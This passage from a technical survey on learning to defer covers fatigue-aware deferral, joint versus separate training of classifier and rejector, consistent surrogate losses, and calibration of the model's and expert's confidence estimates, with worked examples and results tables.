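where λ_k is the share of requests of type k, p_k is the chatbot's success rate on them at full effort, and μ_k is the agent's chance of finishing one in a time slot. Suppose half the requests are simple, with p = 0.8, and half are complex, with p = 0.4. If the agent needs two slots on average for either type, the sum is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, and the queue is manageable. If complex requests take four slots, the sum is 1.4, and the queue grows however the agent's time is divided. Unlike a deferral system, this one does not have to predict the chatbot's failures, because it observes them.

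### Experts who tire

Deferring fewer cases can also keep an expert accurate. Suppose a shift has 200 cases, and the classifier is right 90% of the time on half of them and 60% on the other half. The expert is right 95% of the time for the first 50 readings and 70% after that. A rule that uses the fresh expert's 95% for q(x) defers every case, and the system is right 76.25% of the time. Deferring only the 100 hard cases raises this to 86.25%, because the classifier's 90% accuracy on the easy cases replaces 100 expert readings at 70%.

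*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) trains the reinforcement-learning policy mentioned earlier to make this trade-off. The policy's inputs are the current image and the number of cases the expert has already read. In the simulations, the expert's accuracy first rises as they warm up and then falls to a floor. On the CIFAR-100 images, the expert starts at 70% to 90%, peaks at 80% to 100%, and ends at 40% to 50%, while the classifier is right 65% of the time. The policy should therefore defer many images to a fresh expert and none to an exhausted one. Training also enforces a minimum and a maximum workload. For example, limits of 55% and 65% on the deferral rate produce a coverage of about 40%.

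The policy was more accurate than four existing deferral methods at every level of coverage on four image datasets. However, all the experts were simulated, and the policy had trained on fatigue curves from the same family as the test curves, which gave it an advantage over methods that assume constant accuracy. The simulated experts were equally accurate on every image at a given workload and never recovered during a session. A short break might restore some of a real doctor's accuracy, and a policy that counts only the cases read so far would not account for this.

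## What is lost by training the classifier first

The confidence-comparison rule makes the best use of a given classifier, but a different classifier might have produced a better system. A small network or a linear model often has to give up accuracy on some cases to gain it on others. A classifier trained for average accuracy therefore uses part of its capacity on photographs that the system will send to a doctor anyway. In 2020 Mozannar and Sontag made this their main objection to the method and proposed training the classifier and the rejector together.

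### Two groups and one straight line

Their example has two groups of cases, pictured as points in a plane. The classifier must be a straight line with one label on each side, and the rejector must also be a straight line. In the larger group the expert is always right, but no line separates the labels. In one part of that group the boundary between the labels is a complicated curve. In another part the labels overlap completely, and only the expert has the information to tell them apart. In the smaller group, a line separates the labels well.

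The best system uses the rejector's line to divide the two groups, sends the larger group to the expert, and fits the classifier's line to only the smaller one. Separate training fits the classifier's line to all the cases, and that line probably won't separate the labels in either group.

To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose the larger group contains 70% of the cases. The expert is right on every case in that group, but on only 60% of the cases in the smaller one.

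| Classifier | Accuracy, larger group | Accuracy, smaller group | Classifier alone | System with the comparison rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line fitted to all cases | 75% | 50% | 67.5% | 88% |
| Line fitted to the smaller group | 50% | 100% | 65% | 100% |

Ordinary training chooses the first line because it is right more often on average. The expert is more accurate than that classifier on both groups, so the rule defers every case and the system is right on 88% of them. The second line is a worse classifier, but the system that uses it is right on every case. The rule routes every case correctly in both rows, so better estimates of p(x) and q(x) could not recover the 12 points lost with the first line.

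### One loss for both parts

Joint training would ideally minimise the system's error count. But a small change in the parameters usually leaves the count unchanged, so it gives gradient-based training no direction. Researchers therefore minimise a smooth *surrogate loss*. A surrogate is *consistent*, or Bayes-consistent, if minimising its expected value over all possible functions gives the same decisions as h\* and r\*.

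Mozannar and Sontag built a consistent surrogate by treating "defer" as an extra label. With K labels, the model produces K + 1 scores, and a softmax converts them into positive shares s_1, ..., s_K and s_defer that add up to 1. The system gives the label with the largest share, or defers if s_defer is at least as large as every label's share. For a training case with true label y and expert answer m, the loss is

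−log s_y − 1{m = y} · log s_defer.

The first term falls as the share of the correct label rises. The second applies only when the expert was right, and it falls as s_defer rises.

To find the minimum, fix x and average the loss over y and m. The term −log s_k then has weight η_k(x), the probability of label k, and −log s_defer has weight q(x). The weights add up to 1 + q(x). Since the shares must add up to 1, the weighted sum is smallest when each share is proportional to its weight:

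s_k = η_k(x) / (1 + q(x)) and s_defer = q(x) / (1 + q(x)).

Suppose two labels have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the expert is right with probability 0.8. The three shares are 0.6 / 1.8 = 0.333, 0.4 / 1.8 = 0.222 and 0.8 / 1.8 = 0.444, so the system defers. Dividing the weights by their sum, 1.8, does not change their order, so the system defers exactly when q(x) is at least the largest label probability, which is the confidence-comparison rule. Recovering p(x) and q(x) from the shares takes a further calculation.

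Consistency assumes an unrestricted choice of functions, so the guarantee does not cover the two straight lines. When the expert is right, the loss pushes the model towards both the correct label and deferring. Mozannar and Sontag therefore add a weight α that multiplies the correct-label term on cases the expert got right. Setting α = 1 leaves the loss unchanged, while at α = 0 the classifier learns labels only from cases the expert got wrong.

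Lowering α frees capacity but gives up consistency. Suppose a label has probability 0.9, the expert is right with probability 0.6, and the expert's errors are unrelated to the label. At α = 0, the label has weight 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and deferring has weight 0.6, so the system defers even though the classifier is much more likely to be right.

### Joint training against the comparison rule

Mozannar and Sontag tested the two-group objection on 200 random datasets with ten features, using linear models and an expert who followed the best possible rule for one of the groups. At α = 0, joint training was 6.39 points more accurate on average than the confidence-comparison method (95% interval 3.71 to 9.06) and matched a classifier and rejector trained with knowledge of the groups. At α = 0.5 and at α = 1, the consistent version of the loss, joint training only matched the confidence-comparison method.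 The gain thus came from ignoring labels on cases the expert could handle. Mozannar and Sontag explain that a linear model is not rich enough to fit all the labels and also adapt to the expert.

They also ran comparisons on images and text:

| Test | Simulated expert | Confidence comparison | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2,000 training images | perfect on five of ten classes, guesses on the rest | 62.33% | 70.12% |
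| CIFAR-10H | answers drawn from human annotators' labels | 95.09% | 96.29% |
| Hate speech | less accurate on tweets in African-American English | 92.42% | 92.91% |

These scores are out of date. The CIFAR-10 network classified only 90.47% of test images correctly when trained on the full set, because Mozannar and Sontag deliberately used a small version without the usual data augmentation. The differences between methods matter more than the scores themselves.

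The difference was largest when data were scarce. The confidence-comparison method had to train two networks on the same 2,000 images, while joint training needed only one. With all the training images, joint training's lead, averaged across experts of varying ability, shrank to about one point. On CIFAR-100, the lead was 1.6 points for experts who knew between 30 and 90 of the classes, and the two methods performed equally well for the others.

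On CIFAR-10H, the jointly trained system deferred 48.3% of the images and the confidence-comparison system 20.5%, so the joint system's 1.2-point lead in accuracy took about 28 extra consultations per 100 images. At those deferral rates, the confidence-comparison system would come out ahead if each consultation counted as more than 0.043 of a mistake. If consultations counted for nothing, though, the confidence-comparison system was hardly worth having, since the simulated annotator alone was right 95.22% of the time.

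On hate speech, the two methods scored close to each other and to a system that knew the expert's accuracy for each group of tweets, which scored 93.22%. Mozannar and Sontag also measured how much more often each system wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English than other harmless tweets. This gap in false-positive rates was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for an expert who was equally accurate on both groups. When the confidence-comparison rule combined the two, the gap rose to 0.449. With an expert who was less accurate on the other tweets and had a gap of 0.084, the combined system's gap was 0.151.

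Joint training did not make the gap significantly smaller, so separate training cannot be the whole cause. Both methods minimise total errors, regardless of who suffers them. Mozannar and Sontag argue that joint training makes a fairness constraint easier to add, because the classifier can also adapt to it.

### How large the loss can be

*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) relates the worst-case loss from separate training to the capacity of the models. It measures capacity by the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can do this for three points but never for four, so their VC dimension is 3. Linear classifiers with d features have a VC dimension of d + 1.

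Let H be the class of models available for the classifier and R the class available for the rejector, with VC dimensions d(H) and d(R). For a given pair of classes, take the data and the expert that make separate training look worst, and measure how much higher its system error is than that of joint training. Now choose the pair of classes, among all pairs with these VC dimensions, for which this worst-case gap is smallest. If Δ is the gap for that pair,

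1 / (d(H) + 1) ≤ Δ ≤ d(R) / d(H).

The lower bound applies to every pair of classes, because Δ is the gap for the best pair. A linear classifier with ten features has d(H) = 11, so for some data and some expert, separate training lowers accuracy by at least 8.3 points (1/12). The upper bound is useful only when the classifier has much more capacity than the rejector. If d(H) = 1,000 and d(R) = 11, the gap is between 0.1 and 1.1 points for the best choice of classes. If the two dimensions are equal, the upper bound is 100 points, which is true of any gap.

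The theorem covers problems with two labels and assumes that training finds the exact minimum with unlimited data. It supports the view that little is lost by training separately when the classifier is very large, although the upper bound holds for well-chosen classes, not for every large network. A large classifier may still need an expert, because the expert may have information that is missing from x.

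Charusaie and colleagues also identify a setting where separate training has an advantage. Suppose an expert has answered 5,000 cases, and another 50,000 have true labels but no expert answers. Joint training in its direct form can use only the 5,000, while separate training can fit the classifier on the 50,000. Their bounds on the system's error include a term for learning the classifier, the *Rademacher complexity* of the classifier class, which measures how well the class can fit random labels. This term is typically inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so here it would be about 3.2 times smaller for separate training. The terms for learning the rejector still depend on the 5,000 expert answers.

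The result assumes that H contains the best possible classifier h\*, in which case specialising cannot improve the classifier and joint training has no capacity advantage. It therefore leaves open which method performs better when the classifier is too simple and the expert's answers are scarce. Joint training can also use all the cases if an expert-error predictor fills in the missing answers, as Mozannar and Sontag did on CIFAR-10H.

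### Retraining on the cases the classifier keeps

A simpler way to adapt the classifier is to keep ordinary training but change the training set. Okati and colleagues alternate between routing the cases and training the classifier:

1. Train the classifier on all the cases.
2. Compute the classifier's loss and the expert's loss on each training case, and rank the cases by the difference.
3. Remove the cases where the expert's advantage is largest, up to the limit on deferrals, and train the classifier further on the rest.
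4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. Each round lowers the system's loss, under mild conditions on the loss and the step size.
5. Train a separate model to predict which cases to defer, since a new case has neither a true label nor an expert answer.

They also give a test for whether the original classifier was suboptimal for the system. At the minimum for full automation, the gradients of the loss over all cases sum to zero. If the gradients over the deferred cases do not sum to zero, those over the remaining cases do not either, so a small change in the parameters would improve the classifier on the cases it keeps.

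In a toy regression problem, the true curve alternates between two S-shaped functions, but the model can fit only one such function. The expert's predictions are noisier in some regions than in others. The table gives the average squared error.

| Model | Routing | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all cases | no deferral | 0.0053 |
| Trained on all cases | best routing for this model | 0.0020 |
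| Trained for deferral | best routing for this model | 0.0009 |
| Trained for deferral | routing designed for the other model | 0.0031 |

Deferral accounts for most of the improvement, and adapting the model more than halves what is left. But the last row shows that a specialised model depends on the routing it was trained with. If a clinic loses some of its doctors and lowers its cap on deferrals, a specialised model will have to classify photographs it was not trained to handle.

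Okati and colleagues compared the alternating method with three other deferral methods and full automation on two real datasets, of tweets and galaxy images, over a range of limits on deferrals. The alternating method reached the lowest error in that range, at a limit of 80% for the tweets and 60% for the galaxies. The human answers had an advantage in this test because Okati and colleagues took the annotators' most common answer as the true label and simulated the expert by drawing from the same annotators' answers.

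### The hardness result

Alternating training reaches a local minimum, which may be far from the best pair. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Who Should Predict?* that finding a good pair is hard even when there are only two labels and some linear classifier and linear rejector together make no errors. Unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a linear pair with an error rate of ½ − ε, however small ε > 0 is, where ½ is the error rate of a coin flip. NP = RP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check has a fast randomised algorithm, which most computer scientists think is false. Without deferral, linear programming quickly finds a perfect linear classifier whenever one exists.

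The proof uses an expert who always answers "no". The rejector defers every case on the wrong side of one line, and the classifier answers "yes" to cases on the right side of a second line. The system therefore answers "yes" only for cases on the right side of both lines. Finding a good deferral system in this setting amounts to learning the intersection of two half-planes, which other researchers had already proved hard.

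The theorem concerns the worst case, so many practical problems may still be solvable. Mozannar and colleagues wrote the search for the best linear pair as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each training case, two yes-or-no variables record whether the system defers and whether the classifier errs. The program minimises the number of training errors exactly, and a team can add a cap on deferrals or require equal error rates for two groups. Because the number of variables grows with the training set, the method works only for datasets of moderate size.

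### Realizable consistency

For larger problems, Mozannar and colleagues designed a surrogate that is *realizable-consistent*. If the available models include a classifier and rejector with zero error, minimising the surrogate over those models finds a pair with zero error. The two-line example with invented numbers meets this condition. Their loss is

−2 log( s_y + 1{m = y} · s_defer ).

When the expert is right, the new loss is zero if the model puts its whole share on the correct label, on "defer", or on any mixture of the two. The smallest value of the 2020 loss on such a case is 2 log 2, or about 1.39, with half the share on each option, so it penalizes the model for failing to learn a label that it could leave to the expert. The hardness result still applies to the new loss, because the loss is not convex and training can stop at a local minimum.

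In one simulation with 1,000 training cases, the best possible error rate was 7.5%. The exact program reached 11.2% and the realizable-consistent loss 17.8%. The 2020 joint loss reached 21.4% and beat the other older methods, including confidence comparison. When a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule could together achieve zero error, the exact program and the realizable-consistent loss came close to it, and no other method did. On real datasets, the realizable-consistent loss was only competitive with the best older method.

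The method of Mozannar and colleagues is built around specialisation, but the version they used in practice adds an ordinary classification loss on all the cases. They found that the deferred cases still provide a useful training signal, especially for complex models with limited data. Adding this loss removes the realizable-consistency guarantee.

Realizable consistency alone is not enough either. An extended version of the 2018 loss of Madras, Pitassi and Zemel is realizable-consistent but not Bayes-consistent. Mozannar and Sontag found that a model trained with this loss on CIFAR-10 learned never to defer.

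Mozannar and colleagues could not determine whether their loss had both properties. In *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) proved that it does when the cost of deferring is the expert's error, and introduced a family of losses that includes it. They also proved that, for restricted classes of models and apart from correction terms, if the logarithmic loss is within t of its minimum, the system's error is within √(2t) of its minimum. An excess loss of 0.0002 therefore allows an excess error of up to 2 percentage points.

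In practice, the best version of the new family was only 0.5 to 0.6 points more accurate than the 2020 loss on three datasets, and the results varied about as much from one run to the next. On CIFAR-10H it also answered 76.8% of the images itself, compared with 64.3% for the 2020 loss, which would save a good deal of the expert's time.

### When joint training weakens the classifier

Joint losses have a problem of their own, which consistency does not prevent. In 2022 Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that they can *underfit*, meaning that the classifier fails to learn even its training data well. The trouble starts when the loss includes a fixed fee c for asking the expert. In one standard form, the fee adds a penalty of −c · log s_k for every label k, right or wrong. If the expert is wrong on a case, the best share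 for label k is

s_k = (η_k(x) + c) / (1 + K·c).

With 100 labels, a fee of 0.1, and a case whose label is certain, the correct label gets a share of 1.1 / 11 = 0.10 and each wrong label gets 0.1 / 11 = 0.009. The correct label still has the largest share, so the loss remains consistent. But its lead shrinks from 1 to 0.09, and a model trained on limited data can easily confuse it with another label. In a test on CIFAR-100 with a small network as the classifier and a larger one as the expert, the classifier's training accuracy fell significantly as the fee rose.

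The original 2020 loss applies this penalty only to cases the expert gets wrong, so models trained with it underfit those cases. One remedy, from Narasimhan and colleagues, is to train without the fee and subtract it afterwards in the comparison, as in the rule with a fee.

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *When More Experts Hurt* that having several experts causes underfitting even without a fee. The joint loss adds a term for every expert who answered correctly, so the share of label k at the optimum is η_k(x) divided by 1 plus the sum of the experts' accuracies. With label probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and one expert with accuracy 0.8, the shares are 0.333 and 0.222. With eight such experts, they are 0.081 and 0.054, and the gap between them falls from 0.111 to 0.027.

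In Liu and colleagues' ImageNet test, each new expert specialised in five more dog breeds, so adding one could only improve the best achievable performance. But the accuracy of both the classifier and the system fell as the number of experts grew. They propose counting only one expert per training case, the highest-scoring of those who were right.

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) objects that this repair lowers the scores of all the other experts who were right. An expert who starts with a slightly higher score keeps being selected, and a rare specialist may never be. The paper instead uses a softmax over the labels to estimate η_k(x) and a separate number between 0 and 1 for each expert to estimate that expert's q(x). The loss is the ordinary classification loss plus a weighted average of the experts' log losses. The system then compares the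 largest label probability with the largest q(x). This is the confidence-comparison method again, except that the outputs can share a network's lower layers.

The table gives the system's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts whose skills largely overlap. Asymmetric softmax is an earlier joint loss.

| Method | 8 experts | 16 experts | 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone, no deferral | 91.0% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
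| Separate outputs | 91.8% | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| One expert per training case | 85.8% | 86.0% | 85.9% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0% | 82.7% | 78.3% |

Separate outputs gained about a point over the classifier alone, while the two joint losses fell below it. The method did less well on Covertype, a dataset for predicting forest types, with five trained models as the experts. The system was right on 93.4% of cases, compared with 92.9% for a classifier trained alone. But its own classifier was right on 94.1%, so if the 93.4% and 94.1% cover the same cases, deferring lowered accuracy.

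Separate outputs remove the interference between the experts and the classifier, but the objection about capacity still applies because the classifier's output is still trained on every case without regard to the expert. In the two-group example, a linear version would learn the same compromise line as separate training.

### Classifiers that stay fixed

The capacity objection matters only if a team can change the classifier. A hospital that buys a diagnostic network, or a company that uses a large language model through an online service, usually cannot retrain it. Even a team that owns a large pretrained model will rarely retrain it for one group of experts. When the classifier is fixed, comparing the true p(x) and q(x) is optimal, so joint training cannot improve on it.

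Many teams are in between, keeping a pretrained network fixed and training only its last layer for their task. Mozannar and colleagues give this practice as one reason to study linear models. The last layer is a linear classifier with limited capacity, so it can face the problem of the two groups. But retraining it takes little compute, so a team with enough expert answers could easily test whether a joint loss or a round of Okati's method improves its system.

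Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended the theory to joint training with several experts, where they found losses that are realizable-consistent and proved that one of them is also Bayes-consistent. This required replacing the logarithm in the 2023 loss with a function that stays bounded as the share approaches zero. For a fixed classifier, earlier losses that train only the rejector were consistent but not realizable-consistent when the penalty for deferring was the expert's error. Mao and colleagues give losses with both properties for one classifier and one expert, and for several experts under further assumptions.

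## Making the two confidences comparable

Comparing p(x) with q(x) gives the best decisions when both numbers are exact. In practice, the rejector has only estimates from two models that can be wrong in different ways. The classifier's confidence may be 95% on photographs where it is right 80% of the time, while the expert-error predictor, trained on far fewer examples, may stay close to the doctor's average. If the rejector compares the raw estimates, the classifier will keep photographs that the doctor would have read better.

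A one-sided threshold avoids this problem because it needs the classifier's confidence only to rank cases in the right order. Suppose that in the four-group example the classifier reports the cube root of its true confidence, so that A, B, C and D get 0.99, 0.93, 0.84 and 0.82 instead of 0.98, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.55. A threshold that defers a fixed share of cases still picks the same cases, because their order hasn't changed. But the comparison rule now keeps group B, because 0.93 is higher than the expert's 0.90, and accuracy falls from 83.25% to 80.75%.

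### What an error in either estimate costs

Write p̂ and q̂ for the estimates and p and q for the true probabilities. Suppose the system keeps a case it should have deferred. Then q is greater than p, but q̂ is less than p̂. The accuracy lost on that case is the true gap, which we can split into three parts:

q − p = (q − q̂) + (q̂ − p̂) + (p̂ − p).

The middle part is negative, so dropping it can only make the sum larger:

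q − p ≤ |q̂ − q| + |p̂ − p|.

The same steps apply, with p and q exchanged, when the system defers by mistake, and a correct decision loses no accuracy. So the accuracy lost on any case is at most the error in p plus the error in q, and the system's average loss is at most the sum of the two average errors. A fee c doesn't change the bound, because subtracting c from both q and q̂ leaves the error in q unchanged.

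Suppose the classifier reports 0.90 confidence on group D, where it is actually right 55% of the time. Because 0.90 is higher than the expert's 0.85, the system doesn't defer on D. Accuracy on D falls by 30 points, within the bound of 35. Overall, the system is right on (0.98 + 0.90 + 0.60 + 0.55) / 4 = 75.75% of cases instead of 83.25%.

The actual loss is often far below the bound. If the classifier had reported 0.84 on D, an error of 0.29 would have caused no loss, since 0.85 would still have been higher. Errors in the same direction also cancel. If both estimates on group B are 0.05 too high, the system compares 0.95 with 0.85 and still defers. A team therefore most needs to check its estimates near the boundary where p equals q.

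Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, analyse the simpler problem of comparing one model's probability with a fixed threshold. Miscalibration then does harm only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold, and the loss grows with the distance between the true average and the threshold. If accuracy rises steadily with the score, moving the threshold works as well as recalibrating. A deferral system can move the threshold instead of recalibrating when the expert is equally accurate on every case. Otherwise the threshold is q(x), which varies by case, and the system needs correct probabilities over the whole range of q.

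### Three ways to recalibrate

The usual measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error*. With cases sorted into bins by stated confidence, it is the average gap between mean confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the cases. If the reported confidence is 0.90 on group D and exact elsewhere, the error is 0.25 × 0.35, or 8.75 percentage points.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found calibration errors of 4 to 10 percentage points for most of the networks they tested, and 16.5 points for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. They suggest this happens because a network that gets nearly all its training cases right can reduce the log loss further only by becoming more confident, and the added confidence is not justified on new cases.

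Recalibration keeps the model fixed and learns a function that turns its score into a better probability. It needs cases that the model did not train on, each labeled 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The answers are the classifier's for p and the expert's for q. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) names Platt scaling and isotonic regression as the two most popular methods.

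*Platt scaling* fits two numbers, a and b:

1. Take the model's raw output z, before its conversion to a probability. For a yes-or-no model, z is the logarithm of the odds.
2. Compute 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b)) as the new probability.
3. Choose the a and b that give the lowest log loss on the held-out marks.

The number a stretches or shrinks the scores, and b shifts them. Setting a = 1 and b = log 10 (about 2.3) corrects an expert-error predictor trained with each error counted ten times.

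*Temperature scaling* divides a classifier's raw outputs, one per label, by a single number T before the softmax, and again fits T by the log loss on held-out cases. Outputs of 4, 2 and 0 give the top label a probability of 0.87. With T = 2 they become 2, 1 and 0, and the probability drops to 0.67. The classifier's answer never changes, because dividing by T keeps the order of the labels. For a yes-or-no model, temperature scaling is Platt scaling without the shift, so it can't move a score across 0.5. If tenfold counting has pushed a true q of 0.80 down to 0.29, no temperature can raise it back to 0.80.

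*Isotonic regression* assumes only that accuracy never falls as the score rises:

1. Sort the held-out cases by score and treat each one as a block whose value is its mark.
2. Wherever a block has a lower value than the block before it, merge the two and give the merged block their average.
3. Repeat until the values never fall.
4. Give each new case the value of the block that its score falls in.

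In the four-group example with 0.90 reported on D, the order by score is C, B, D, A, and the accuracies in that order are 0.60, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.98. D's accuracy is lower than B's, so the method merges the two groups at 0.675. The expert's 0.90 and 0.85 are both higher than 0.675, so the system defers B and D again, and accuracy returns to 83.25%.

Guo and colleagues measured the calibration error, in points, before and after:

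| Network and task | Before | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 images | 16.53 | 4.99 | 1.26 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet photographs | 5.48 | 4.77 | 1.86 |
| Averaging network, news articles | 8.02 | 5.52 | 4.11 |
| TreeLSTM, film reviews with two labels | 6.63 | 1.65 | 1.84 |

Temperature scaling did clearly better on the tasks with many labels, but Guo and colleagues had fitted a separate isotonic function for each label there. Deferral needs only one function, for whether the answer is right, so it is closer to the last row. With many marked answers, isotonic regression can then do better. *UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) calibrated a small language model on 22,500 held-out search queries. Isotonic regression cut the calibration error from 0.12 to 0.03, while temperature scaling cut it only to 0.08.

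There are usually fewer marked answers for the expert than for the model. Kotte shows that the error of isotonic regression shrinks with the cube root of the number of cases, so halving the error takes eight times as many cases. Methods with many parameters do even worse on small samples. *Matrix scaling*, an extension of Platt scaling that has thousands of parameters when there are 100 labels, raised the calibration error on the CIFAR-100 network from 16.53 to 25.49 points. A team with a few hundred expert answers is probably better off using Platt scaling for q.

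### Calibrated scores that still mislead

The merged score of 0.675 is calibrated, since the classifier is right on 67.5% of the cases that receive it. But it is wrong for every one of those cases, because the classifier's true accuracy is 0.80 on B and 0.55 on D. Without a fee, this does no harm. With the fee of 0.15, the expert's net figure on B is 0.75, which is above 0.675 but below the true 0.80. The system therefore defers B by mistake, and accuracy minus fees falls from 77.00% to 75.75%.

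Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this kind of error *grouping loss*. They measure it by the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same score, and prove how much accuracy it can lose. The loss can be largest when the calibrated score is close to the threshold. Suppose an expert is right on 67.5% of both B and D. The scores tie, and the rule defers everything with that score, for an accuracy of 67.5%. Keeping B and deferring D would give (0.80 + 0.675) / 2 = 73.75%. The loss of 6.25 points is half the standard deviation of the true probabilities, which is the largest loss possible for that standard deviation.

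An extreme case of grouping is a model that gives every case the same score. In the four-group example, the classifier would always report its average accuracy, 0.7325, and the expert-error predictor would always report the expert's, 0.80. Both scores are perfectly calibrated but have no discrimination, and the rule sends every case to the expert because 0.80 is higher. The table compares this with the other distortions so far.

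| What the two models report | Calibration error of p | Accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| True p and q | 0 | 83.25% |
| Average accuracy on every case | 0 | 80.00% |
| Cube root of p, true q | 16.4 points | 80.75% |
| True values, except p = 0.90 on group D | 8.75 points | 75.75% |

The largest calibration error in the table does less harm than one about half its size, because the smaller error falls on the group where the right decision matters most. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. Across six pretrained models, 14 hate-speech datasets and 11 thresholds, standard calibration errors barely predicted how much recalibration would improve a model's decisions. An estimate that counted only the decisions recalibration would flip explained 88% of the variation in the gain from recalibrating with isotonic regression.

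Once B and D have the same score, no recalibration that uses only the score can separate them. A team has to use the input as well, for instance by recalibrating separately for each hospital or age group. Perez-Lebel and colleagues split the cases into regions by their features and recalibrated within each. This took little computation, but it improved results less than retraining the model's last layer or adding a second model on top. Among methods that used only the score, none did better than isotonic regression.

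*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) shows that, in selective prediction, a function that preserves the order of the scores can't improve the risk-coverage curve, because the same cases are rejected at any given coverage. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling greatly reduced the calibration error but left the classifier about as far from a perfect ranking as before. Averaging five separately trained networks closed more of the gap because it changed the order.

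This result does not carry over to the confidence-comparison rule. Rescaling p but not q changes how cases rank by p − q, which determines who gets each case. In the four-group example, isotonic regression preserved the order of the classifier's scores, apart from the tie, and still recovered 7.5 points.

### Joint losses and the expert's probability

A team that trains the two models separately can recalibrate each of them. The joint softmax loss from 2020 makes this harder, because one softmax produces the shares for all the labels and for deferring. At the optimum, the deferral share is s = q / (1 + q). Solving for q gives

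q = s / (1 − s).

A perfect expert has q = 1 and therefore s = 0.5, so a share above 0.5 is meaningless. But a softmax can output any share up to 1. If s is 0.6, the formula puts the expert's chance of being right at 150%. The conversion also magnifies errors. Near s = 0.5, an error of 0.01 in s becomes an error of about 0.04 in q.

In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) checked how often this happens by training a network on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and guessed on the other five. The estimate of q was above 1 on 39.4% of the test images. They illustrate a possible cause with a case where the expert is perfect and the classifier can only guess between two labels. The correct shares are then 0.25 for each label and 0.5 for deferring, but training may settle on a solution that gives nearly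 all of the share to deferring, which is what one might expect.

Such a model can still defer correctly, since it compares the shares directly. This becomes a problem when a team needs q itself, for example to subtract a fee after training or to tell a doctor their estimated reliability. Rounding every estimate above 1 down to 1 doesn't solve it. Verma and Nalisnick still measured a calibration error of 7.58 points after rounding, and the rounded estimates put the expert's chance of being correct at 100% on a large part of the images.

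Their alternative is a *one-versus-all* loss, which gives each label its own yes-or-no output and adds one more for the expert. Write u_k for the output of label k and u_e for the expert's, each between 0 and 1. With the usual log loss, a training case with label y contributes

The loss for one example is −log u_y − Σ_{k≠y} log(1 − u_k) − log u_e if the expert was right. If the expert was wrong, the last term is −log(1 − u_e) instead.

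At the minimum, u_k equals the probability of label k and u_e equals q(x), so comparing the largest u_k with u_e is the confidence-comparison rule. The last term is the ordinary training loss of an expert-error predictor. The full loss is consistent, like the softmax version. Its drawback is that the label probabilities need not add up to 1, so two labels can both get 0.8.

In the CIFAR-10 test, the one-versus-all loss reduced the calibration error to 3.01 points with no loss of accuracy. On photographs of skin lesions, where the expert was a second network that also saw data such as the patient's age, the distance between the distributions of predicted and true expert error fell from 26.7 to 8.0. With several experts, the softmax estimate for expert j divides that expert's share by 1 minus the shares of all the experts, so an error in one expert's share changes the estimates for the others,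 as Verma and colleagues point out. For two experts with q = 0.8, each share should be 0.308. If the first expert's share is 0.1 too high and the labels' total share is 0.1 too low, the estimate for the second expert rises from 0.80 to 1.08. One-versus-all outputs don't affect each other in this way, though the paper reports trade-offs between the two losses in practice.

In *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) traced the fault to the loss's symmetric treatment of its outputs. The 2020 loss makes the shares for the labels and for deferring sum to 1, but the label probabilities alone sum to 1, and q can add anything from 0 to 1. They proved that any loss in this family that treats all its outputs alike has the same defect, with or without a softmax.

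Their *asymmetric softmax* uses an ordinary softmax over the labels alone. Let e_k be the exponential of label k's score, S their sum, M the largest of them, and d the exponential of the deferral score. Then

p = M / S and q = d / (S − M + d).

For two labels with e = 6 and 4 and a deferral value of d = 16, p is 0.6 and q is 16 / (4 + 16) = 0.8. The estimate of q never exceeds 1. It rises with d and equals p exactly when d = M, so picking the largest score is the same as comparing the two probabilities. The training loss is the usual classification loss plus the log loss on whether the expert was right. A √(2t) bound like the one in the previous section holds for this loss, and Cao and colleagues prove that the bound covers both the classifier's own error and the system's.

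They compared the three losses on CIFAR-100 and on a set of noisy photographs. The CIFAR-100 expert was right 75% of the time on 60 of the classes and guessed on the rest. The experts for the photographs were simulated from human answers.

| Task and loss | System error | Coverage | Calibration error of q, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, joint softmax | 24.1% | 60.3% | 18.7 |
| CIFAR-100, one-versus-all | 22.8% | 79.8% | 6.1 |
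| CIFAR-100, asymmetric softmax | 22.5% | 92.6% | 5.6 |
| Noisy photographs, joint softmax | 15.1% | 26.4% | 22.9 |
| Noisy photographs, one-versus-all | 14.2% | 21.6% | 11.6 |
| Noisy photographs, asymmetric softmax | 12.6% | 39.5% | 8.1 |

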